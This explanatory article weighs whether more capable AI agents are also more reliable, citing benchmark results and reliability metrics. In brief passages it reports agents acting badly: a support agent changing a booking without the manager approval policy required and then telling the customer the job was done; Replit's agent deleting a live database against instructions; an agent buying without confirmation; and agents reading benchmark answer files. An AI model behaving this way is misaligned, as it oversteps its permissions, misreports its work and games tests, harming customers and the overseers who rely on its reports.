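# Does making AI agents more capable make them more reliable?

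## What reliability means for an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a booking system and reading the results before it takes the next step. Its capability is what it can do, while its reliability is how dependably it does it. A reliable agent succeeds consistently and still works when its circumstances change slightly, and its failures are predictable and do limited harm.

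An agent can be capable of a task without being reliable at it. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) describes a test in which a traveler with a $1,450 hotel booking asks a customer-support agent to switch the reservation from a suite to a deluxe room. Company policy requires a manager to approve the change first. Microsoft researchers ran the same request under the same policy 20 times with Qwen3.8-27B, a model whose weights anyone can download. In 15 runs, the agent changed the room without approval, refunded money, closed the support ticket and told the traveler that the job was complete. In the other five, it did not make the change.

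The booking was one of 507 business tasks in a larger experiment. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) found that the same model solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once in 20 runs, but only 10.9% of them in all 20. So the model can do most of these tasks, but a company could leave it to do very few of them unsupervised. The question is whether greater capability alone will close that gap or developers will have to close it by other means.

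### The parts of an agent

A language model only produces text. The **harness** (some papers say "scaffold") is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory, instructions, retries and checks. When the model writes a request to look up a booking, the harness performs the lookup and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The choice of harness can change the success rate a good deal, so the rate describes the model and harness together. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 100 everyday tasks in up to five harnesses each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 65.3% of its attempts in a harness called Pi and 55.4% in Claude Code.

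A **run** is one complete attempt by an agent at one task. To compare runs, researchers reset the files and databases to the same starting state each time. The runs still differ, mainly because a model picks each word partly at random. Turning that randomness off does not remove all the variation. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite tiny rounding differences in the arithmetic, which change with the load on the server, as a remaining cause.

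A small difference early in a run can change its result. Li (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, asked a document-search agent in commercial use 739 questions, ten times each, and traced where pairs of runs first diverged. In a fifth of the diverging pairs, the first difference was how many searches the agent launched at its first step. The agent found the right page at least once for 69.4% of the questions, and in all ten runs for 50.9%.

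The **context window** is the amount of text a model can take in at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Everything the agent uses at a given step has to fit inside it, including the instructions, the rules, the conversation so far and the tool results. In the hotel experiments, Qwen3.8-27B had a context window of 65,536 tokens, and the company's policy manual alone was 3,684 words long.

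**Reasoning effort** is how much a model writes or computes for itself before it answers or acts. Vendors usually offer it as a setting. Koc and colleagues ran most of their models at low, medium and high effort, but for a few they could only turn reasoning on or off.

**Planning** means working out a sequence of steps before taking them. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which tests customer-service agents, describes a failure to plan. A shopper wanted to exchange two items, but the store's rules allowed only one exchange call, so the agent had to list both items before making it. The agent, running on GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best models, exchanged one item straight away and could no longer exchange the other.

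### Counting successes

Three measures recur throughout the research on agents:

- **pass@1** is the average chance that a single run succeeds.
- **pass@k** is the chance that at least one of k runs at the same task succeeds.
- **pass^k** (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k runs at the same task succeed.

Programmers were using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, before agents became common. It suits their work because tests show whether a program works, and one working program is enough. Yao and colleagues brought pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, to agents in 2024 because each customer service customer gets only one conversation. In their test, a second language model plays the customer, and the grader compares the store's database at the end with the correct final state. GPT-4o succeeded in just over 60% of single runs on the retail tasks,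 but its pass^8 was below 25%.

If an agent has a chance p of succeeding at a task, and its runs are independent, then all k runs succeed with probability p^k and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Averaging over the tasks gives pass^k and pass@k. Nobody knows p, so researchers estimate both measures from n recorded runs, of which c succeeded. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, the estimates for one task are:

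pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Suppose an agent succeeds in three of four runs. The runs form six pairs. Three pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 0.5. Every pair contains at least one success, so pass@2 is 1.

Two agents can have the same average success rate but differ in how consistently they solve each task. For example, on the same ten tasks, Agent A might always solve six and never solve the other four, while Agent B has a 0.6 chance of solving each task on every attempt.

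| | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Agent B | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.08 |

A benchmark that reports one run per task would rank A and B equally. Most businesses would rather deploy A. Once the staff have learned which four tasks it fails, they can give those to a person and let A do the other six unsupervised. With B, any task may fail on any day, so somebody has to check every result, which takes up much of the time the agent saved. B would also treat identical customers differently. Rabanser and colleagues imagine an airline agent that grants the same refund request three times in five, and point out that the airline could face legal claims as well as angry passengers.

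B is the better choice when attempts do no harm and results are easy to check. A programmer with a thorough set of tests can run B five times, keep whatever passes, and end up with nearly all ten tasks done. An agent that issues refunds can't be run this way, because every attempt moves money.

A and B differ in **outcome consistency**, the degree to which repeated runs of the same task all succeed or all fail. A is perfectly consistent, including on the four tasks it always gets wrong. Consistency doesn't guarantee quality, since an agent that always failed every task would also get a perfect consistency score.

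Real agents fall between A and B. In the ShellBench experiments, GPT-6 Astra had a pass@1 of 62.5%, a pass@3 of 75.1% and a pass^3 of 48.8%. An agent like A with the same average would have scored 62.5% on all three measures, while one like B would have had a pass@3 of about 95% and a pass^3 of about 24%. GPT-4o's 2024 result also falls between the two, since an agent like B with its average would have had a pass^8 of only about 2%. Many of these failures come from tasks that the agent usually or always gets wrong, and the rest are due to chance.

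How consistently an agent succeeds varies from model to model. On the business tasks of Li and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 averaged 66.5% and Qwen3.8-27B averaged 51.7%. The gap was much wider on pass^20, which measures how likely a model is to succeed in all 20 runs of a task. Claude Opus 5 scored 47.5%, more than four times Qwen3.8-27B's 10.9%.

### Changed wording, stated confidence and harm

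Repeating an identical task tests only part of what people want from a dependable agent. It doesn't test how the agent handles altered inputs or faulty tools, so *ReliabilityBench* (2026) adds tests of both to the pass^k measure from τ-bench.

**Robustness** is the share of its success rate that an agent keeps when the wording, tools or data formats change but the task does not. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a travel-booking agent that books the right flight when a user asks to leave on "Friday morning", but searches for the wrong date when a colleague writes "Friday AM". If such rewording lowers an agent's success rate from 60% to 45%, the agent has kept three quarters of it.

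Two further properties concern what an agent reports about its own chances of success. **Calibration** is how closely its stated confidence matches its actual success rate, on average. Suppose a code-review agent gives a confidence figure with each warning, and a team blocks any change when the figure exceeds 85%. If the warnings marked 90% are right only 55% of the time, the agent is badly calibrated and the team is blocking a lot of good code.

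**Discrimination** is the ability to give higher confidence to tasks that will succeed than to tasks that will fail. Suppose the same agent now gives every warning 70% confidence, and 70% of its warnings are right. It is perfectly calibrated, but the team can't use those scores to decide which warnings to check. Conversely, a very overconfident agent may still rank its answers in the right order, in which case the team can accept the top half and review the rest.

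Reliability also depends on how bad an agent's failures are, which no measure based on success rates can capture. For example, two file-management agents may each succeed 80% of the time, but one occasionally puts a document in the wrong folder while the other occasionally deletes a shared drive.

### Why the engineering definition transfers badly

Engineers settled decades ago on a definition of reliability, which Rabanser and colleagues summarize as the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. This definition works well for a water pump because everyone agrees what a failed pump looks like, the operator knows roughly how much water it will have to move, and the manufacturer states the temperatures and pressures it can stand. An engineer can therefore test a batch of pumps and calculate the average time between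 failures. AI agents have no agreed definition of failure, no predictable workload, and no stated operating limits.

There is no agreed definition of failure for an AI agent. In one ShellBench task, the agent must pick a restaurant that a whole group can reach, afford and eat at, and name the files behind the choice. Across all models and harnesses, 828 of 846 attempts picked the right restaurant. Only 220 passed all nine checks, and 518 failed only because they left out a required source. The success rate is 98% or 26%, depending on whether a correct but poorly sourced recommendation counts as a failure. Graders can be too lenient as well as too strict. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent in τ-bench can pass even if it breaks the store's policy by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm it, because the final database is correct. In 477 of their 507 tasks, Li and colleagues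 also grade only the records that the agent leaves behind, so an agent could do the right thing, tell the customer something false about it, and pass.

No one knows the distribution of demands an agent will face, because it may meet any web page, tool or user request. Koc and colleagues made an unusual effort to reflect real use, deriving their tasks from patterns in more than 10 million real requests to personal assistants. Li and colleagues do not claim that their tasks represent business work in general. A company whose customers mostly bring harder or stranger requests than a benchmark contains should expect a different failure rate, and it can't tell from the benchmark score how different the rate will be.

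Operating conditions also change, so a rate measured in November may not hold in later months. An airline's database may start returning dates in another format, a vendor may replace the model, and users change their habits once they learn what the agent can do.

Pass^k is the closest equivalent agent researchers have to the engineers' measure, but it uses a number of runs instead of a period of time. Benchmark designers get around the three gaps by writing the checks that define failure, choosing the tasks, and resetting the environment before each run. Pass^k values are meaningful under those choices, but it is uncertain whether they hold under others. Rabanser and colleagues defend such working measures as a starting point, noting that software engineers counted defects and estimated failure rates well before they had a theory of software reliability.

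### Three views

Researchers disagree about whether making models more capable will make agents more reliable. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *New Paper* that reliability is a separate property that lags behind capability and will keep holding back the use of agents unless developers work on it directly. A second view is that reliability follows from capability, because an agent that almost never fails has few unpredictable failures, and that the way to get dependable agents is to keep building better models. A third view is that reliability comes from the system around the model, where engineers can add retries, independent checks and hard limits on what the agent may do, so that a fallible model still produces dependable work.

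## The view that reliability is a separate problem

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University distinguish between how often an agent fails and what its failures are like. An agent's success rate, which they call accuracy, measures only how often it fails. A better model fails less often, but its remaining failures can be as erratic as before. The researchers therefore want developers to measure and improve reliability for its own sake.

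They point to products that looked capable in internal tests and then failed in public. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database in 2025 despite instructions not to. OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot told businesses they could do things that were illegal. The group believes reliability tests would have exposed each weakness before release. For example, rewording the requests to Replit's agent would have shown whether it still followed the ban on deleting the database. They did not run these tests on the products, so this is reasoning from hindsight.

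The view appeared earlier in research on language models. Rabanser and colleagues cite *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) for the claim that a highly capable system can be unreliable. Their own, milder finding about agents is that newer models have become somewhat more reliable, but that accuracy has risen much faster.

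### Four concerns from safety engineering

Rabanser and colleagues surveyed the standards for aircraft, reactors, cars and similar industries and found four recurring concerns: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Engineers in these fields do not certify a system on its average performance.

Consistency means the system behaves the same way whenever conditions are the same. A reactor's protection system must respond the same way whenever conditions call for a shutdown, and the US Federal Aviation Administration requires flight-critical software to run deterministically. Robustness means performance declines gradually as conditions get worse. Aviation regulators require tests of sensors in extreme temperatures, turbulence and vibration. A car safety standard covers accidents in which every part works as designed but a sensor can't handle the scene in front of it.

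Predictability means that people know in advance when and how the system is likely to fail. Nuclear engineers model thousands of possible failures and estimate the probability of each, and many safety systems switch to a restricted mode when uncertainty gets too high. Safety, in the group's narrow sense, means that failures do limited harm. Aviation regulators aim for at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours but tolerate far more frequent minor faults.

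The Princeton group argues that these industries arrived at the same concerns independently, so the list probably reflects something general about machines that people depend on. A different list could include how much of the time a system is running and how easily people can repair it, which engineers count as part of "dependability". The group leaves both out because they depend on the servers, not on how the agent behaves.

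### How the scores work

Rabanser and colleagues score each dimension from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. They designed the measures so that higher accuracy would not automatically raise the scores.

Consistency has three parts with equal weight. The most important for users is outcome consistency, which compares the results of repeated runs:

outcome consistency = the mean over tasks of (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when half the runs succeed. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². With five runs, a task scores 1 if all of them succeed or all of them fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed.

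The first preprint had an error in this formula. It used an estimator meant for inferring a whole population's variance from a small sample, which made the variance of any mixed result larger than the maximum it was divided by. The resulting scores were negative and the program raised them to zero, so a task with four successes in five runs and a task with three both scored zero. Four readers independently spotted the error, and the group corrected it in the final version, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026.

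The second part of consistency is how similar an agent's path is between runs of the same task. It averages two comparisons, one of the mix of actions (searches, file reads, edits and so on) and one of their order. The order is compared by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence of actions into the other, then dividing by the length of the longer one. The third part is how much the agent's use of resources, such as time and money, varies between runs. An agent scores badly if the same request could cost a few cents today and several dollars tomorrow.

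Robustness is a ratio of two success rates, capped at 1:

robustness = min(accuracy under changed conditions / accuracy under normal conditions, 1)

The group calculates robustness separately for faulty tools, altered data formats and reworded instructions, then averages the results. The cap stops an agent from earning extra credit if it happens to improve after a change. Since only the ratio counts, a weak agent can score well. For example, Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from March 2024, completed 20.5% of a set of simulated airline customer-service tasks but has a robustness score of 0.98 in Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

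Predictability compares the confidence an agent states with what happened:

predictability = 1 − the mean over tasks of (c − y)²

In this formula, c is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The mean squared error is called the Brier score. An agent that is 90% confident loses 0.01 when it succeeds and 0.81 when it fails. On average, it does best by stating its true chance of success. The group also reports calibration and discrimination separately. Discrimination is the share of success–failure pairs in which the agent gave the success higher confidence, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

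The safety score multiplies how often an agent breaks a rule by how serious the violations are:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

Only the worst violation in each task counts, and it scores 0.25 if its severity is low, 0.5 if medium and 1 if high.

The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness. In Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores 0.839 for consistency, 0.844 for predictability and 0.973 for robustness, which average to 0.89. It broke a rule in 6.4% of the tasks, with an average severity of 0.60, so its safety score is 1 − 0.064 × 0.60, or 0.96.

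Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an average would hide the failures that matter most. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still have an excellent average. They think a company should treat safety as a hard requirement, so that a good consistency score can't make up for a bad harm score.

### Fifteen models, two benchmarks

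The group tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the oldest from March 2024 and the newest from May 2026. The study therefore leaves out later models such as GPT-6 Astra.

The first of its two benchmarks, GAIA, has 165 questions that call for web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. Each question has one short correct answer, and people typically answer more than 90% of the questions correctly. The second is the airline part of τ-bench, where agents handle bookings and refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues kept only the other 26. They used one harness for each benchmark and acknowledge that another harness might produce a different reliability profile.

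Their protocol calls for five runs of each task. Where they could, they set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks words, to zero. Users can't change this setting in reasoning models, so those ran with their defaults. The variation measured at zero temperature comes from other causes, such as server load. Developers often choose a higher temperature to get better answers, so the results may overstate how consistent agents are in everyday use.

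For the rewording test, GPT-4o wrote five versions of each task in the style of hurried users, with typos, abbreviations and missing words. A formal question about the population of a capital city became "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower? (most recent census)". For the faulty-tool test, a program disrupted each tool call with a probability of 0.2, mostly by returning timeouts, server errors or messages that the agent had made too many requests. Another program changed formats, such as by turning a departure time of "14:00:00" into "2:00 PM" or renaming the fields in a booking record.

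After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Any customer can ask for such a rating, while some of the more elaborate methods researchers use to estimate confidence require looking inside the model, which companies that use commercial models generally can't do. GPT-4o assessed safety by reading the record of each run and looking for broken rules, such as changing a booking without authorization or skipping an identity check.

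The final version also closed some loopholes in GAIA. The group found that agents could open a file containing the answers, could tell from file names which benchmark they were taking, and in many cases went straight to websites that hosted the answers. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public dashboard, describes the fixes and gives the corrected scores.

### What improved in two years

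Reliability rose over the 24 months, but by less than a buyer might expect from the accuracy figures. The scores below, from Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google, show this pattern in Google's models. "Reliability" is the overall score.

| Model | Released | GAIA accuracy | GAIA reliability | τ-bench accuracy | τ-bench reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 52.5% | 0.78 | 71.8% | 0.81 |
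| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 76.2% | 0.82 | 82.1% | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 46.7% | 0.74 | 59.0% | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 79.2% | 0.84 | 80.8% | 0.86 |

The Pro models fit the group's account well. On GAIA, their accuracy rose by 24 percentage points while their reliability rose only from 0.78 to 0.82. The cheaper Flash models fit it less well, because their reliability gains of 0.10 on GAIA and 0.14 on τ-bench are hard to call small. The accuracy and reliability columns also measure different things on different scales, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of how far reliability lags accuracy.

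Across all 15 models, reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. According to Princeton University, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. The university's *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists a reliability score of 0.79 for GPT-5.5, which answered 62.8% of the questions correctly, and the same score for an agent that answered only 34.4% correctly. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that the structure of the tasks matters. An airline agent on τ-bench has a short list of tools and a database that responds the same way each time, while a GAIA agent has to navigate the open web. They add that differences in difficulty or test procedure may also contribute.

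Consistency improved little. Averaged over the two benchmarks, outcome consistency ranged from 0.55 to 0.87. (An essay by three of the group, written before the correction, gave 30% to 75%.) The same model's consistency can also vary with the kind of work. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists its consistency as 0.84 on the airline tasks and 0.61 on GAIA.

Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The group attributes this to larger models knowing more ways to solve a problem, and so varying more from run to run. An agent can also be consistent because it nearly always fails. This is the main reason the least accurate agent on GAIA, with 12.9% of its answers correct, has an outcome consistency of 0.84, the same as Gemini 3.5 Flash with 79.2% correct. The group recognizes this effect in its comparison of easy and hard questions, where some models became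 more consistent as the questions got harder.

Agents varied more in the order of their actions than in the actions they chose. On GAIA, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.82 for using a similar mix of actions across runs, but 0.61 for performing them in a similar order. Changes in order make an agent harder to audit, since a reviewer who has approved one sequence of steps may see a different one next time. Rabanser and colleagues take these changes as a sign that planning is unstable, but they concede that a flexible agent may get past obstacles that would stop a rigid one. They let users leave this part out of the score.

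Faulty tools lowered most agents' success rates only slightly. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their success rate when the program injected faults, and all 15 kept at least 91% when it changed data formats. But the fault test was mild. In the group's outline of the code, the program itself retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of recovery, so only about one call in fifty stays broken.

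Rewording the questions lowered success rates more. On GAIA, agents kept between 66% and 100% of their success rate when the same questions were written in the style of a hurried user. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 69%, so its accuracy fell from 46.7% to about 32%. Its successor, Gemini 3.5 Flash, kept 88%. On τ-bench, most of the leading models lost very little. The group's explanation is that an airline request, however clumsily phrased, leads to one of a few possible sequences of tool calls. On the open web, a slightly different reading of the question can send the agent on a different search, and each later step builds on the misunderstanding.

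Agents became better at estimating their overall chance of success, but they did not steadily become better at predicting which tasks they would fail. On GAIA, the calibration score rose from 0.63 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.79 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, while discrimination fell from 0.77 to 0.57, not far above guessing. The trend in discrimination was better on τ-bench, where GPT-5.2 scored 0.57 in Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and GPT-5.5 scored 0.72.

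Much of the rise in the overall scores came from predictability, the dimension least independent of accuracy. An agent that always states 100% confidence gets a predictability score equal to its success rate, so it would appear more predictable just by succeeding more often.

The clearest progress was in safety. Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64% of the airline tasks, compared with 6.4% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's violations were only slightly less severe, averaging 0.60 against 0.70 for Claude 3 Haiku. The most common violation across all the models was a wrong charge or refund.

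Rabanser and colleagues use this unevenness as part of their argument. Calibration and rule-following improved noticeably while consistency and discrimination hardly moved, whereas one would expect them to improve together if reliability simply came with capability. The group suggests that developers may have trained for the first two on purpose, which would mean that targeted work is effective. They can't confirm this because the companies keep their training methods secret, and they acknowledge that consistency and discrimination may be harder to improve.

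### Would a capable enough agent be reliable anyway?

One objection is that measuring reliability separately is redundant. An agent that succeeded at every task would be perfectly consistent, could truthfully claim 100% confidence every time, and would have no failures that could cause harm. On this view, developers should concentrate on capability, and reliability will follow.

Rabanser and colleagues agree that this is true at perfect accuracy but consider it uninformative at any lower accuracy. They draw a comparison with fairness in systems that classify people. A classifier that never makes a mistake can't make more mistakes about one group than another, but fairness still needs a separate test because real classifiers make mistakes. The most accurate agent in their study averaged 80.0% over the two benchmarks. They also expect researchers to keep writing harder benchmarks as agents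 improve, so the leading agents will probably stay well short of perfect accuracy on the benchmarks in use at the time.

Agents with similar accuracy below 100% can still differ in reliability. On GAIA, four agents answered between 30% and 35% of the questions correctly, but their outcome consistency ranged from 0.58 to 0.73, and they kept between 71% and 100% of their success rate when the questions were reworded. A buyer could not have learned from accuracy alone which of the four could handle a badly typed request.

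The evidence is weaker among the most accurate agents. The top four on GAIA, which answered between 68.5% and 79.2% of questions correctly, all have an outcome consistency of 0.83 or 0.84. Their discrimination still ranges from 0.57 to 0.80, so the separate measures have some use. But their similar consistency is what one would expect if differences shrink as accuracy rises.

In their essay, Rabanser and colleagues say an agent doing high-stakes work unsupervised would have to be 99.9% to 99.999% accurate before its remaining failures no longer mattered. An agent that handles 1,000 requests a day at 99% accuracy gets ten of them wrong every day, and if the failures are unpredictable, the company can't know which ten without checking all 1,000. At 99.999%, it makes one mistake in about 100 days. Rabanser and colleagues don't think agents built on language models are on course to reach such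 figures, though they add that time will tell.

They also consider whether they are wrong about the pace of progress. Reliability can improve more slowly than accuracy and still improve quickly, and extending their first results in a straight line would put it at 100% within three years. They reject that projection because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the one before, so going from 90% to 99% would take about as much effort as going from 99% to 99.9%.

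That assumption rules out the failure rate falling in a straight line to zero, but it doesn't show that progress will be slow. If every tenfold cut takes the same effort, the speed of progress depends on how long one cut takes, which the essay doesn't estimate. This is probably the main disagreement between the Princeton group and those who expect better models to solve the problem, since both sides could accept that each cut takes the same effort and still disagree about whether the necessary cuts will take two years or twenty.

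The group acknowledges as a further weakness that it chose the measures itself and that other researchers might choose differently. To guard against picking measures that favored its hypothesis, it settled the list before running any experiments.

### Assisting people and replacing them

How much reliability an agent needs depends on whether a person reviews its work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish augmentation, in which a person reviews what the agent produces, from automation, in which the agent's output is the final action. A programmer who gets a poor suggestion from a coding assistant can delete it, and the group thinks this is why coding assistants spread so widely despite their faults. When a customer-service agent issues a wrong refund, the money moves before anyone can catch the mistake. An agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably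 at the rest may therefore be good for augmentation but unacceptable for automation.

For some kinds of assistance, consistency isn't desirable. A writing assistant shouldn't produce the same story every time, and a brainstorming tool should offer different ideas when asked again. The group therefore advises companies to weight the dimensions according to the work, and to drop any that conflict with it.

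Agents have done extremely well on capability benchmarks, but their economic effects have been gradual. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that one reason is the gap between capability and reliability. Employers can let an unreliable agent help their staff, but they can't give it the whole job. They also mention that benchmarks may overstate capability when test questions leak into training data, and that organizations are slow to change how they work.

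Some evidence suggests that users experience this problem. In an Anthropic survey of more than 80,000 people about AI, published in 2026, the most common concern was unreliability, including the burden of checking results.

Arachne's *AI's Reliability Gap* takes the economic argument further, citing a 2026 study by Demirer, Yang and Musolff of 100,000 software developers. Coding agents raised the developers' coding activity by 180% but their product releases by only 30%, with no appreciable effect on how much people used the resulting apps. The essay argues that software developers still see modest returns even though they have already done much of the reorganizing that economists often say delays the effects of a new technology.

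Unreliable agents could explain the figures, since time spent checking and repairing code would hold back releases. Other explanations are also possible, such as a shortage of product ideas or of customers for more apps. Nobody in this debate has yet shown that firms with more reliable agents get larger economic gains, which would be more direct evidence, so the link between reliability and the economy remains a plausible hypothesis.

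Rabanser and colleagues want companies to set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a trial to unsupervised work, much as an aircraft needs certification before it carries passengers. They recommend that companies report and investigate agent failures as airlines do, and that the requirements get stricter as an agent gets more freedom to act. They also want benchmark designers to run each task several times, vary the wording, data formats and tools, and repeat the tests at intervals.

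Developers could train agents directly for the dimensions that lag. One of the essay's more speculative ideas is to let an agent try many strategies during development, then make it follow one fixed plan once deployed. This would keep some of the agent's flexibility while giving the company something closer to an ordinary, repeatable workflow.

Rabanser and colleagues leave open whether such targeted work will be necessary, which they call "the gazillion-dollar question". General methods, such as reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and giving models more computation when they answer, might improve every dimension of reliability at once.

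## The view that reliability follows from capability

The second view is that agents are unreliable mostly because they are not yet capable enough. A better model makes fewer mistakes at each step, so it completes more of its runs, even if nobody works on reliability specifically. Sholto Douglas, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, popularized the phrase "nines of reliability" (as in 90%, 99%, 99.9%) on the *Dwarkesh Podcast* in March 2024. Douglas said that agents had not taken off because models lacked these nines and so could not chain tasks together with a high enough chance of success. A year later Douglas, by then at Anthropic, thought that a lack of context and trouble with large, sprawling jobs had held agents back more than a lack of nines.

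METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the length of task agents can complete has grown at very similar rates whether METR requires 50% or 80% success. It expects the same at higher success rates, which researchers can check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) similarly reports that agents inside the company took on more complex research tasks over the year and succeeded at them more often.

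### Small errors over many steps

Suppose a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and a single failed step ruins the run. If the failures are independent, the whole run succeeds with probability pⁿ. Setting pⁿ to 0.5 gives the number of steps an agent can complete half the time:

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

Replacing 0.5 with another success rate gives the length the agent can reach at that rate.

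| Success per step | Steps at 50% | Steps at 80% | Steps at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Raising an agent's success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% would barely change its score on a test of single steps, but it would let the agent complete tasks ten times longer at any given overall success rate. It would also make the agent more reliable on tasks it could already sometimes complete, raising its success rate on a 69-step task from 50% to 93%.

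This would explain why agents that know how to do each part of a job still fail at the whole job. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observes that agents often seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills and knowledge needed for single steps. Training may help, since reinforcement learning often raises the success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) more than the chance of at least one success in k attempts (pass@k).

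The formula doesn't account for agents correcting their own mistakes. An agent that notices and fixes nine in ten of its mistakes does as well as one that makes a tenth as many and fixes none. Reliability may therefore improve faster with better models than their raw error rates suggest.

It also assumes that errors are independent, and many aren't. Experiments on executing long tasks suggest that earlier mistakes can make later ones more likely. Other errors recur from run to run. For example, the hotel agent skipped the manager's approval in most of its runs, and making fewer errors elsewhere would not have prevented that.

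### How METR measures task length

Steps are hard to count consistently, so METR measures a task by how long it takes a person. An agent's **time horizon** is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed at a stated rate. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, and the agent usually finishes them several times faster than a person would.

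METR's main test suite has 228 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, METR paid skilled professionals to attempt the work and averaged the times of those who succeeded. Each agent then attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a curve to the results, which is easiest to read as odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure):

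odds of success = (h / t)^β

Here t is the length of the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds are even. The horizon at any other success rate p follows from the same curve:

p-horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The 50% horizons have grown quickly. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives 3.5 minutes for the first version of GPT-4, from 2023, and 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025. The doubling time was 196 days measured from 2019, 131 days measured from 2023 and 89 days measured from 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview later reached at least 16 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

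### Do the 50% and 80% horizons rise together?

By METR's formula, the 50% horizon is 4^(1/β) times the 80% horizon. If β is the same for every model, so is this ratio, and a better model's curve has the same shape but lies further to the right. Success then rises at every task length. With a ratio of five, for example, each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds of success at any task length by about 1.8. A model with a one-hour 50% horizon would complete half of one-hour tasks, a successor with a five-hour horizon would complete 80%, and one with a 13-hour horizon would complete 90%.

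METR's original estimates allow a test of this over several generations of models:

| Model | 50% horizon (minutes) | 80% horizon (minutes) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 5.4 | 1.0 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 9.2 | 1.7 | 5.5 |
| o3 (2025) | 94 | 21 | 4.4 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 138 | 27 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (2025) | 173 | 32 | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 289 | 27 | 10.6 |

For OpenAI's models, the ratio stayed near five while the horizon grew more than thirtyfold. This is good evidence that reliability follows from capability, because nobody had to make GPT-5 reliable at five-minute tasks separately from making it able to do two-hour ones.

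Claude Opus 4.5 breaks the pattern, because its 50% horizon is more than twice GPT-5's but its 80% horizon is the same. Claude Opus 4.6 looked similar, with a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour. Readers discussing the blog post *METR Time Horizons* called this a break in the trend, though some of them, and some METR staff, suspected that noise had inflated the recent 50% figures.

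A research note by METR attributes much of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons to failures on easy tasks. Under the fitted curve, a strong model should almost never fail a very short task, so a few such failures make the whole curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. When the note's author changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours, reducing the ratio between them to a little over four.

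So the ratio may not have changed much. But the failures on short tasks did happen, and they are the kind that worry people who want dependable agents. Giving them less weight makes the curve a better measure of the model's capability but a worse measure of its reliability.

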